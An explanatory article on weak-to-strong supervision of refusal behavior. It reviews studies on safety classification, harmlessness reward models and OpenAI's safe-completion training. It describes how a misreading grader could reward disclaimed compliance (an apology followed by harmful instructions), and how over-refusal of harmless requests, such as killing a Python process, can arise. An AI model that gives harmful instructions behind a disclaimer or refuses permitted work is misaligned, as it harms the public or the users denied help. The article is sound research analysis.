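# From safety classification to generated refusals: what weak supervision can teach a stronger model

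## What does a weak supervisor teach when it teaches refusal?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to outperform a less capable model whose judgments it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying it as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Developers shape large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in large part by having people judge their answers. This works while people can tell good answers from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a million lines of intricate code, which human reviewers could not reliably judge as safe or unsafe to run.

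People also teach models safety in this way, and much of that teaching concerns refusal. A model has to learn which requests to decline, which to answer in full and which to answer only in part. Its refusal policy is its learned tendency to respond in each of these ways, given the request and its context. When a model knows more chemistry or computer security than the people who judge its answers, those people are teaching refusal while they understand only part of what the answers would enable.

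### The setup and its yardstick

Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the human supervisor, on tasks with known correct answers. They train this model, the weak supervisor, on some of those answers and then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. A larger model, the strong student, trains on these weak labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the larger model, the ceiling model, on correct labels. Its score represents how well the larger model can do without label errors.

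The student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, since its training rewards matching the weak labels. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large model picks up many relevant distinctions during pretraining, the first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text. The weak labels may only need to indicate a distinction that the student can already draw. Burns and colleagues also name two ways the experiment may be easier than the real case. A model pretrained on human writing may copy human errors much more easily than a small model's errors. Pretraining text also already contains human-level performance on many of the test tasks, so the student's ability may be easier to draw out than an ability no human has displayed. This second problem probably applies to refusal, because people have written a great deal about what one should not help others do.

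The usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched the ceiling model. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and trained the medium version on those labels. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863. The student closed 0.025 of the 0.138 gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.181.

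Much higher PGR values are now possible. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. All three of their test tasks involve choosing between two labels, as do the 22 language benchmarks in the original experiments. PGR can be calculated from any score, but researchers have mostly used accuracy on questions with two possible answers.

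### A question about car thieves

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot which strategies car thieves find most effective. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, mention this question in explaining a change to OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior. Under the older policy, a model refused any prompt that sought advice for wrongdoing or came too close to seeking it. The newer policy turns on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and it permits a broad overview of commonly known methods. The chatbot could respond in at least five ways:

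- A hard refusal declines and gives nothing of substance. It may be one sentence long.
- A refusal with redirection also declines, but offers something nearby, such as advice on protecting a parked car.
- A safe partial answer describes car theft in general terms. It might mention that some thieves look for unlocked cars and others steal keys, without naming tools or giving steps.
- Disclaimed compliance opens with an apology, or a reminder that theft is a crime, and then supplies usable instructions.
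- Full compliance supplies the same instructions without the preamble.

A safe partial answer and disclaimed compliance are easy to confuse because the first may contain no refusal language and the second can begin exactly as a refusal does. Two recent labeling guides classify responses by content. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested actionable material as compliance, and an on-topic answer stripped of actionable specifics as refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, uses much the same rule, but adds that an answer offering only "general principles" counts as compliance once the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

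The terminology is less settled than the rule. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "partial compliance" for a vague, non-actionable reply and classes it as a refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* uses the term for an answer that provides some of the harmful content, and counts it as compliance.

The right answer also depends on the user's stated intent. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model may give the broad overview to a user who merely asks. If the user has announced a plan to steal a car, the model should politely decline, even though the overview contains nothing that the policy otherwise forbids.

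### Four objects of supervision

Researchers who supervise a model "on safety" may be giving it any of four training signals. Each requires a different kind of output, and the model can make different errors with each.

| What the supervisor supplies | What the student outputs | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| A label on a prompt | A class for the request, such as safe or unsafe | The class differs from the trusted label |
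| A label on a response | A class for a finished answer, read together with its prompt | The class differs from the trusted label, as when disclaimed compliance passes for a refusal |
| A ranking of two fixed responses | A score for each of the two | The worse response gets the higher score |
| A written response | An answer in its own words | The answer contains harmful substance, or withholds help that it could safely have given |

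The safety experiment of Ye and colleagues belongs in the first row. Their dataset held 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones, and they measured how accurately the model told them apart. A student trained this way would label the question about car thieves "unsafe", or perhaps "safe". All five answers share that prompt, so either label would apply equally to all of them and could not distinguish the apology from the instructions.

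Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much prompt labels and response labels differ. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models with downloadable weights and collected 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and response. A language model labeled each pair by whether the response complied with a malicious intent, and two human annotators labeled 1,050 of the pairs as a check. The source datasets marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two labelers agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.06.

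Those agreement figures need careful reading because "malicious" means prompt injection in two of the source datasets, which contributed about five in six of the malicious prompts by the paper's breakdown. A prompt injection is an attempt to override a system's instructions, and it need not ask for anything dangerous. How often models differed on the same prompt is a better guide to the car-thief case, because that count does not depend on what the prompt label means. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, and all seven did so on only 18 of them. The other 491 prompts each got a harmful answer from at least one model and a safe answer from at least one other.

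Teaching a model to refuse based on how a prompt looks can also make it sensitive to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical data on setting off a pyrotechnic charge, one worded neutrally and the other slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3, whose safety training centered on refusals, answered the neutral request in full and refused the other outright. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, but both answers are consistent with a policy that learned much more about sorting requests than about what an answer may contain.

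A label on the response does better. Under the content rule above, it would separate the two refusals and the safe partial answer from both kinds of compliance, but it would still treat a curt refusal and a useful overview as equals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a moderation tool with separate labels for the harmfulness of the prompt, the harmfulness of the response and whether the model refused. It explains the separation with a question about how to "kill" a Python process, a routine computing task. A model that answers and a model that refuses because it mistakes the request for violence both produce harmless responses, so a harmfulness label cannot show that the refusal was a mistake. The labels are also less reliable than the word "trusted" suggests. Three annotators agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused (a kappa of 0.72) and less well on whether the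 response was harmful (0.50).

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests how a student ranks responses. Each example is a prompt with two prewritten responses, one of which the dataset records as preferred for its harmlessness. The student scores each response and is correct when the preferred one gets the higher score. The choice of pairs limits what this test can reveal. If a student always ranks a hard refusal above full compliance, it can tell the two extremes apart, but we don't know how it would rank a hard refusal against a safe partial answer. To test that, someone has to include such a pair and decide which response is better.

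When the task is to write a response, the student has to produce text instead of inspecting it. No single response is correct, because two overviews of car theft can both be acceptable and share hardly a sentence. A person or a model therefore has to read what the student wrote to score it.

### From judging answers to writing them

Training a model to write answers requires different methods from training it to classify them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce target answers token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Preference optimization trains it to favor answers that a judge ranks or scores higher. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and a reward model, a separate model trained on preferences between responses, gives each a single numerical score. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which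 uses ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the difference between SFT and preference methods as one of scale: SFT adjusts the model one token at a time toward a specific response, while preference methods act on the whole response and teach the model which responses are better and which to avoid.

A weak supervisor can write the target answers, and a student trained on them by SFT learns from every sentence, including any instructions that follow an apology. It can also rank answers that the student writes, and the ranking then determines which of the student's behaviors training reinforces.

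A student model that learns to label safety well could help train another model to give safe answers, but Burns and colleagues did not test this. They treat safety as a question of whether a given behavior endangers people's lives or well-being. If a strong student learned to answer that question better than its weak supervisor, developers might use the student as a reward model and train another system against its scores. That system might then learn to write safe answers. In their reward-modeling experiments, Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of responses and left out the reinforcement learning. They list both complicated generative tasks and optimization against the learned reward model as future work.

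That step is uncertain because the student selects the text during preference optimization, whereas the experimenter selects it in a test on fixed responses. The student may arrive at kinds of answer that the weak supervisor never labeled. It could sort every prompt correctly, pass every test on refusals and full compliance, and still respond to the question about car thieves with a warning followed by instructions. Success at labeling prompts, labeling responses and ranking fixed pairs therefore may not predict success when the student has to write the answer.

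## What have weak-to-strong experiments on safety measured?

In most weak-to-strong experiments on safety, the student labels or ranks text it did not write. In the few where the student writes its own text, another model usually grades it.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On the language benchmarks, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap.

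"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested chess puzzles. The student had to generate the best next move, but each puzzle has only one, so anyone with the solution can check the answer. PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size.

The results were much worse on reward modeling than on the language benchmarks, and Burns and colleagues leave open why. They used data from the training of ChatGPT, for which people had compared several responses to the same query. The student learned from a weak model's predictions of those comparisons. Its PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Of the three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to training a chatbot to refuse, since a reward model can later shape what the chatbot writes.

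One problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a person supervising a more capable model would not have.

Two other remedies work without correct labels. One is an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The other remedy, which Burns and colleagues used for reward modeling, is to first train the student to reproduce the conversations in the dataset, ignoring which responses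 people preferred. This added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR. Also stopping training at the peak brought the PGR to 0.3 to 0.4.

### Sorting prompts and continuing sentences

Ye and colleagues wanted tasks closer to safety than these benchmarks. Their "safety" task was to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, so the student's PGR of 0.181 measures classification performance.

The task may also have been fairly easy. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write safe prompts, and the examples they print are about topics such as the cultural significance of music festivals and the development of the World Bank. Prompts like these probably differ from unsafe ones in subject and tone as well as in danger, so a model could sort many of them correctly without understanding what an answer would enable. A harder test would include harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the question about killing a Python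 process.

In a second version of the experiment, several weak supervisors voted on each label. Voting raised the scores, but PGR fell to 0.174. This can happen because PGR is measured from the supervisor's score. If voting had raised the supervisor from 0.725 to 0.750, for example, and the ceiling had stayed at 0.863, the student would have needed about 0.770 to keep its old PGR. A developer who wants to miss fewer unsafe prompts would still choose voting.

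The student did write text in the toxicity task. Each model continued the opening of a sentence, and Perspective API, an automated service that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem, graded the continuation. The average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. Lower is better here, but the PGR formula still works if one reverses both differences:

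PGR = (0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200) ≈ 0.63

Ye and colleagues instead report 0.373, which is the share of the gap that the student left open, (0.222 − 0.200) / (0.259 − 0.200). By the usual definition, the student recovered about 63% of the gap, a better result than the reported figure suggests.

We can still learn little about refusal from this experiment. The prompts were sentence openings, so there was no request to decline. Toxicity is also different from danger, so politely worded instructions for stealing a car could get a low toxicity score. Nor does the score measure whether a continuation makes sense. In one printed example, the opening is about virtual-reality sickness, but the student's continuation moves on to New York City and a black knight. It scored 0.455, slightly less toxic than the supervisor's 0.505. The strong model wrote a sensible continuation and scored 0.014.

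The appendix does include an example of a refusal. When asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, the strong model apologized and declined. The weak model replied with a remark about being grateful to its parents, and the student replied that it had nobody to thank, so neither of them refused or complied. A PGR computed from prompt labels does not depend on any of these replies.

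The remaining task, legal reasoning, was also a classification task. The models had to decide whether a passage, such as one on how advertisers collect data, was relevant to a user's question.

### Ranking responses by harmlessness

Ranking responses at least depends on the answers. Yang and colleagues tested students on harmlessness preferences, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses this design, with small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Its training and test pairs are random samples of 4,000 from one dataset, so the student is never tested on an unfamiliar kind of prompt or answer.

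In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the test pairs come from a different source than the training pairs. They used three harmlessness datasets. Anthropic Harmless records which of two responses people preferred, PKU-SafeRLHF contrasts safer responses with less safe ones, and RAIL applies several responsible-AI criteria.

For each dataset, Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of the training pairs, with correct labels. This supervisor then gave each pair in the other half a probability that one response was better than the other. A student with about eight billion parameters learned to match those probabilities, and a ceiling model of the same size learned from correct labels. All of them then faced test pairs from their own dataset and from the other two, with no further training. Le and colleagues ran the experiment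 on two model families, Llama and Qwen. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Weak supervisor | Student | Anchored student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
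| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 89.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 61.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 77.0 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | RAIL | 89.2 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 68.6 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 96.5 |

On familiar data, all three students beat their supervisors, and two also beat the ceiling model. On unfamiliar data, accuracy depended much more on the dataset than on the quality of the labels. The student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 90.8% on that dataset but only 64.2% on Anthropic Harmless. The ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, did little better, falling from 89.3% to 64.9%. The student trained on Anthropic Harmless had no such loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it beat the student trained on that dataset.

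Le and colleagues measured this across all their transfer tests, half of which concern helpfulness. On average, the student scored 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels from the target dataset. They attribute 5.2 of those points to the change of dataset, which also lowers the score of a student trained on correct labels, and only 1.2 to the weak labels.

The harmlessness results are also milder than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over Llama and Qwen, students trained in the plain way beat their supervisors by 1.8 points on familiar data and 1.7 on unfamiliar data. No student scored below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset, though one tied. Some of these gains are smaller than a point, and the standard deviation over three training runs was as high as 0.77, so single comparisons deserve little weight.

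Results from more elaborate methods supported the warning more clearly. In the SEAM method, the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles and the weak model then selects the label. A Qwen student trained this way on PKU-SafeRLHF reached 91.3% on that dataset, more than any other Qwen student trained on it. On Anthropic Harmless it scored 55.1%, not far above guessing and 8.5 points below its supervisor. The confidence loss that had worked well on the language benchmarks also had mixed effects. It gave a Qwen student a PGR above 15 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only because the ceiling model led the supervisor by less than a tenth of a point. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored slightly below its supervisor.

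Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal representations toward the peculiarities of one dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before this training. It then adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = weak preference loss + λ × representation distance

The first term is small when the student matches the supervisor's probabilities. The second is a penalty equal to the average squared difference between the student's internal activations and those of the frozen copy, measured only on the response. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, and the smallest worked best, so the student apparently needs some freedom to change.

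The improvement on harmlessness was modest. The anchored students led their supervisors by an average of 2.3 points on familiar data and 2.0 on unfamiliar data, according to the paper's table of accuracies. (Its table of gains differs in a few cells, which would make the second figure 2.1.) Anchoring helped most when Llama moved from PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL, doubling the student's lead from 2.3 points to 4.6, but it reduced the lead when Qwen moved from Anthropic Harmless to PKU-SafeRLHF. The gain was larger in one helpfulness case, where a Llama student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 1.5 points to 8.2.

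The datasets also differ in how often the preferred response is the longer one, which matters for refusal. It was longer in 43% of the pairs in Anthropic Harmless, 38% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 34% in RAIL, compared with 56% to 59% in the three helpfulness datasets. A reward model that only scored shorter responses higher would probably beat chance on all three harmlessness datasets, but it would also rank a one-sentence refusal above a careful overview of car theft. Le and colleagues reported the lengths to describe how the datasets differ and did not test whether their student models had learned this shortcut.

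Le and colleagues tested whether better ranking leads to better selection by having the reward models pick the best of four candidate responses. The test used a helpfulness dataset, and anchored students chose the best response more often, by 2.2 points on average. They leave both open-ended generation and training a chatbot against these reward models for future work.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

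In *Generalizing Trust*, Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student that learns a task from a supervisor can also end up with more of a trustworthiness property, such as fairness, than the supervisor has. They added training terms that encourage the property. When both models were trained with these terms, the student improved on its supervisor in fairness and in two kinds of robustness, but not in privacy.

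In an earlier version of the paper, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the individual experiments, in which a Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. To test fairness, they had the models predict incomes from census data and measured how far the predictions differed between men and women. To test robustness, they had the models classify text with an unfamiliar style, such as Shakespearean wording, or with small changes designed to cause errors.

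Improving the supervisor alone was not enough. Special training raised its accuracy on deliberately altered text from 71% to 78%, but a student trained on its labels in the ordinary way did not surpass it. Only robustness to unfamiliar style improved from supervisor to student under every training arrangement. If refusal behaves like the other properties, a careful supervisor would not be enough either, though none of these tasks involves a harmful request.

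Privacy was the only task in which the models generated text freely. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each model the beginning of an email from the Enron Corporation and measured how much of the original continuation it reproduced. Even with privacy training, the supervisor reproduced 14% and the student 26%. This is only weak evidence that generation itself kept the student from outperforming its supervisor, because larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, and the ceiling model did not protect privacy better than the small supervisor either.

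### Students that write their own answers

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing generated refusals under weak supervision. The student was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and its supervisors were three models with seven or eight billion. The supervisors first learned from trusted answers. They then answered new prompts, and the student learned to imitate those answers.

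Several rounds of DPO followed. In each pair, the preferred answer came from a supervisor. When the supervisors' answers differed, Lyu and colleagues used the one to which the student assigned the highest probability. The rejected answer came from a copy of the student that they had deliberately trained to behave badly. They also trained the supervisors on the student's answers so that the supervisors would give better answers in the next round.

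The student's harmlessness improved by every measure that Lyu and colleagues used. On prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, an independent reward model gave an average score of 58.5 to a student that only imitated its supervisors and 70.3 to one that had gone through three rounds. The reward model has 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as each supervisor and far fewer than the student. GPT-4 and human evaluators also compared answers. On the same prompts, the humans compared the new student with one trained with the confidence loss, and preferred the new student's answers in 69% of comparisons and the other's in 14%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 90% and 1%.

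These are freely written answers with human verdicts on harmlessness, which is more than the other studies offer. However, the supervisors wrote the target answers and did not judge the student's. The main results compare training methods with one another, not with a ceiling model, so they give no PGR. A human preference between two answers also doesn't show whether the preferred one was a hard refusal, a safe partial answer or the less harmful of two bad answers.

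Lyu and colleagues included reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model scores candidate answers for harmlessness. Its reward-model score was below that of plain imitation on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, at 56.4, but above it on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 59.2 against 51.4. The human evaluators compared the new method only with the strongest alternative of each type, which did not include RLAIF.

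*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) does use a weak model as the judge. A model with 125 million parameters supplied preferences between pairs of responses. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters learned from these preferences and then wrote their own answers. They could score higher than students trained on human preferences. The scores came from a large reward model, with GPT-4 as a stand-in for human evaluation. The underlying data mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so a student could score higher by being more useful on ordinary requests, without getting better at refusing.

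*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also includes generated answers and uses ChatGPT-4o to compare their harmlessness. In an example about a lethal poison, a student trained with the paper's method of combining several weak supervisors gave a detailed warning about the dangers of poison. ChatGPT-4o judged this answer safer than the one the dataset marks as preferred. A verdict of "safer" does not show whether a warning replaces harmful information or comes before it.

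No published experiment appears to have trained a stronger model on a weak judge's safety judgments and then had people grade the answers that model writes freely.

| Study | Object supervised | Student output | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language benchmarks | Label with two possible values | A label | Known answers |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Next move | A move | Known best move |
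| Burns and colleagues, reward modeling | Preference between fixed responses | A score for each response | Recorded human preferences |
| Ye and colleagues, safety | Label on a prompt | Safe or unsafe | Dataset labels |
| Ye and colleagues, toxicity | Continuation of a sentence | A continuation | Perspective API |
| Yang and colleagues | Preference between fixed responses | A score for each response | Dataset preferences |
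| *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Preference between fixed responses | A score for each response | Dataset preferences |
| Le and colleagues | Preference between fixed responses | A score for each response | Dataset preferences, including unfamiliar datasets |
| Sun and colleagues, fairness and robustness | Class label | A class | Known labels, and differences between groups |
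| Sun and colleagues, privacy | Continuation of an email | A continuation | Match with the original email |
| *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* | Preference between fixed responses | A free answer | Reward model and GPT-4 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, preference alignment | Preference between responses | A free answer | ChatGPT-4o |
| Lyu and colleagues | Written answer | A free answer | Reward model, GPT-4 and human evaluators |

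## What must a refusal policy decide beyond refusing or complying?

A question about which strategies car thieves find most effective could come from a worried owner, a novelist or a thief. If the model refuses, it fails the owner and the novelist, but a detailed answer would also help the thief. A deployed model therefore needs a policy on how much information to give and in what circumstances, as well as which requests to decline. Most weak-to-strong experiments leave these choices out.

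### Why intent makes a poor boundary

Yuan and colleagues consider OpenAI's older refusal training a strong defense against openly malicious prompts. But it depended on what a user seemed to intend, and people can hide their intent. In the pyrotechnics example, o3 gave the details when the request was worded neutrally.

Intent is also little help with dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are common in biology and computer security. A biology student and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about viruses in the same words. If the model can only comply or refuse, it must either turn away the student or risk giving the attacker detailed help. A general answer could teach the student something while giving the attacker little to act on.

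Under the newer policy, an answer is unsafe if it meaningfully facilitates harm, which it can do through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas for wrongdoing. Even a short answer can do this. Two sentences explaining why a thief's device failed on a particular car would probably violate the policy, while several paragraphs giving a broad overview of car theft might not. A judge therefore has to know which details would help a thief, and a weak supervisor may not.

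### Training a model to help in part

Yuan and colleagues call their method safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. It builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

The training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behavior or privacy, and each category has its own written policy. The developers add the relevant policy to the prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a judge model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The new model is then trained to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt alone, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it when the policy isn't in the prompt.

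The instructions for writing these answers offer three response modes:

- A direct answer deals with a harmless request in full.
- A safe-completion gives general, non-operational guidance on a restricted topic.
- A refusal with redirection declines, briefly explains why and suggests something constructive.

In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in their bag. The target answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair. The question about car thieves would call for a safe-completion.

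Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to safety-related prompts, and two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for either of two reasons: the answer does what the user asked, or it serves the user's wider interests through a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

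r = h × s

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets little. If a full answer would break the policy, the model can still get a good reward by offering safe help instead.

### One misread answer

Suppose the model writes three answers to the question about car thieves. The scores below are invented. In the last column, the safety grader wrongly scores disclaimed compliance as nearly safe, at 0.9 instead of 0, perhaps because the answer opens with an apology.

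| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Correct safety score (s) | Correct reward | Reward after the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Disclaimed compliance | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

When the responses are scored correctly, the safe partial answer gets the highest reward. After the misreading, complying with a disclaimer gets the highest reward instead, so training would push the model to apologize and then give instructions.

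Smaller errors in the safety score can also change how responses rank. A mistaken score of 0.2 would give disclaimed compliance a reward of 0.18, more than the hard refusal receives, and any score above about 0.78 would put it ahead of the safe partial answer. Because *s* is multiplied by *h*, raising *s* by a given amount raises the reward by that amount times *h*, so the same error adds the most reward to detailed harmful answers that best serve the user's request.

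The grader could also make the opposite mistake by treating the overview of car theft as a violation and scoring it 0. The hard refusal would then earn the highest reward, 0.10, and the model would learn to refuse questions it could have answered safely in part.

### Did it work?

Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models in a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety training data, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completion. The second compared o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the difference between them to safety training alone.

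The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and marked each answer safe or unsafe. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. However, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably milder. GPT-5's safety was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

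Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point in the controlled comparison. The rating scale partly explains this gain. A bare refusal gets a 1, an answer that educates the user about safety gets a 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives can get a 3. A model that adds suggestions to its refusals will therefore score higher, even if a user who wanted help with a crime has no interest in them.

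GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other model and about half a point more helpful.

All of these figures come from model graders, and models also filtered the SFT answers and supplied the reward. If the graders used in training and testing both failed to detect disclaimed compliance, the model could learn to produce it and the test would record an improvement. Human reviewers provide a partial check. Three to five of them independently compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's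 policy.

| Human verdict | Refusal-trained, controlled | Safe-completion, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helping the user with avoiding harm. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. This is good evidence that the gains were not just a result of how the graders scored answers.

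The reviewers' judgments are weaker evidence about technical danger, because OpenAI recruited them for their record on general knowledge work and they may not recognize the one detail that makes a set of instructions usable. Yuan and colleagues also didn't vary the strength of the graders, so we don't know whether a model could learn safe-completion from a grader much less capable than itself.

### Alternatives can be harmful too

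A model that offers something after refusing can still cause harm through what it offers. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) count these failures separately in *ALTSTEER*. Their method uses activation steering, which changes a model's behavior without further training by adding numbers to its internal activations while it writes. They find one direction in the activations that distinguishes refusing a harmful request from complying with it, and another that distinguishes an explained refusal with an alternative from a bare one. When the model's internal state points toward refusal, the method steers along both directions. The push toward refusal starts strong and fades, while the push toward an explanation and an alternative grows.

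Kwon and colleagues tested the method on Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They report more constructive safe responses to harmful requests, with performance on harmless tasks preserved. Their measurements are also useful for judging other refusal policies. GPT-4o first checks whether a response refuses and whether it offers an alternative. The leakage rate is the share of responses with an alternative that are unsafe, which leads to a second measure:

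safe alternatives = share of responses with an alternative × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a model offers an alternative in 80% of its responses, and 5% of the responses with an alternative are unsafe. Then 76% of all responses contain a safe alternative, and 4% combine a refusal, or at least an alternative, with harmful material. A refusal rate alone could count many of these unsafe responses as successes. The leakage rate counts them as unsafe, provided that the grader checks the text after the refusal.

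### What users prefer

Safe-completion training rewards helpfulness as well as safety, so it matters whether chatbot users like partial answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 480 participants in the United States. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate neutral questions, such as how vaccines work, along with a benign and a malicious motive for asking each one. Human annotators checked the motives. For the vaccine question, a participant might play a medical student with an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

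GPT-4o also wrote five responses to each question: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to something related, partial compliance and full compliance. Each participant read eight responses, half under a benign motive and half under a malicious one, and rated each on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and frustration. This produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

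Partial compliance was the best-liked alternative to full compliance. Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and raised frustration by 2.85, while partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 and raised frustration by 1.11. An explanation did nearly as well as partial compliance on transparency, but not on helpfulness or satisfaction.

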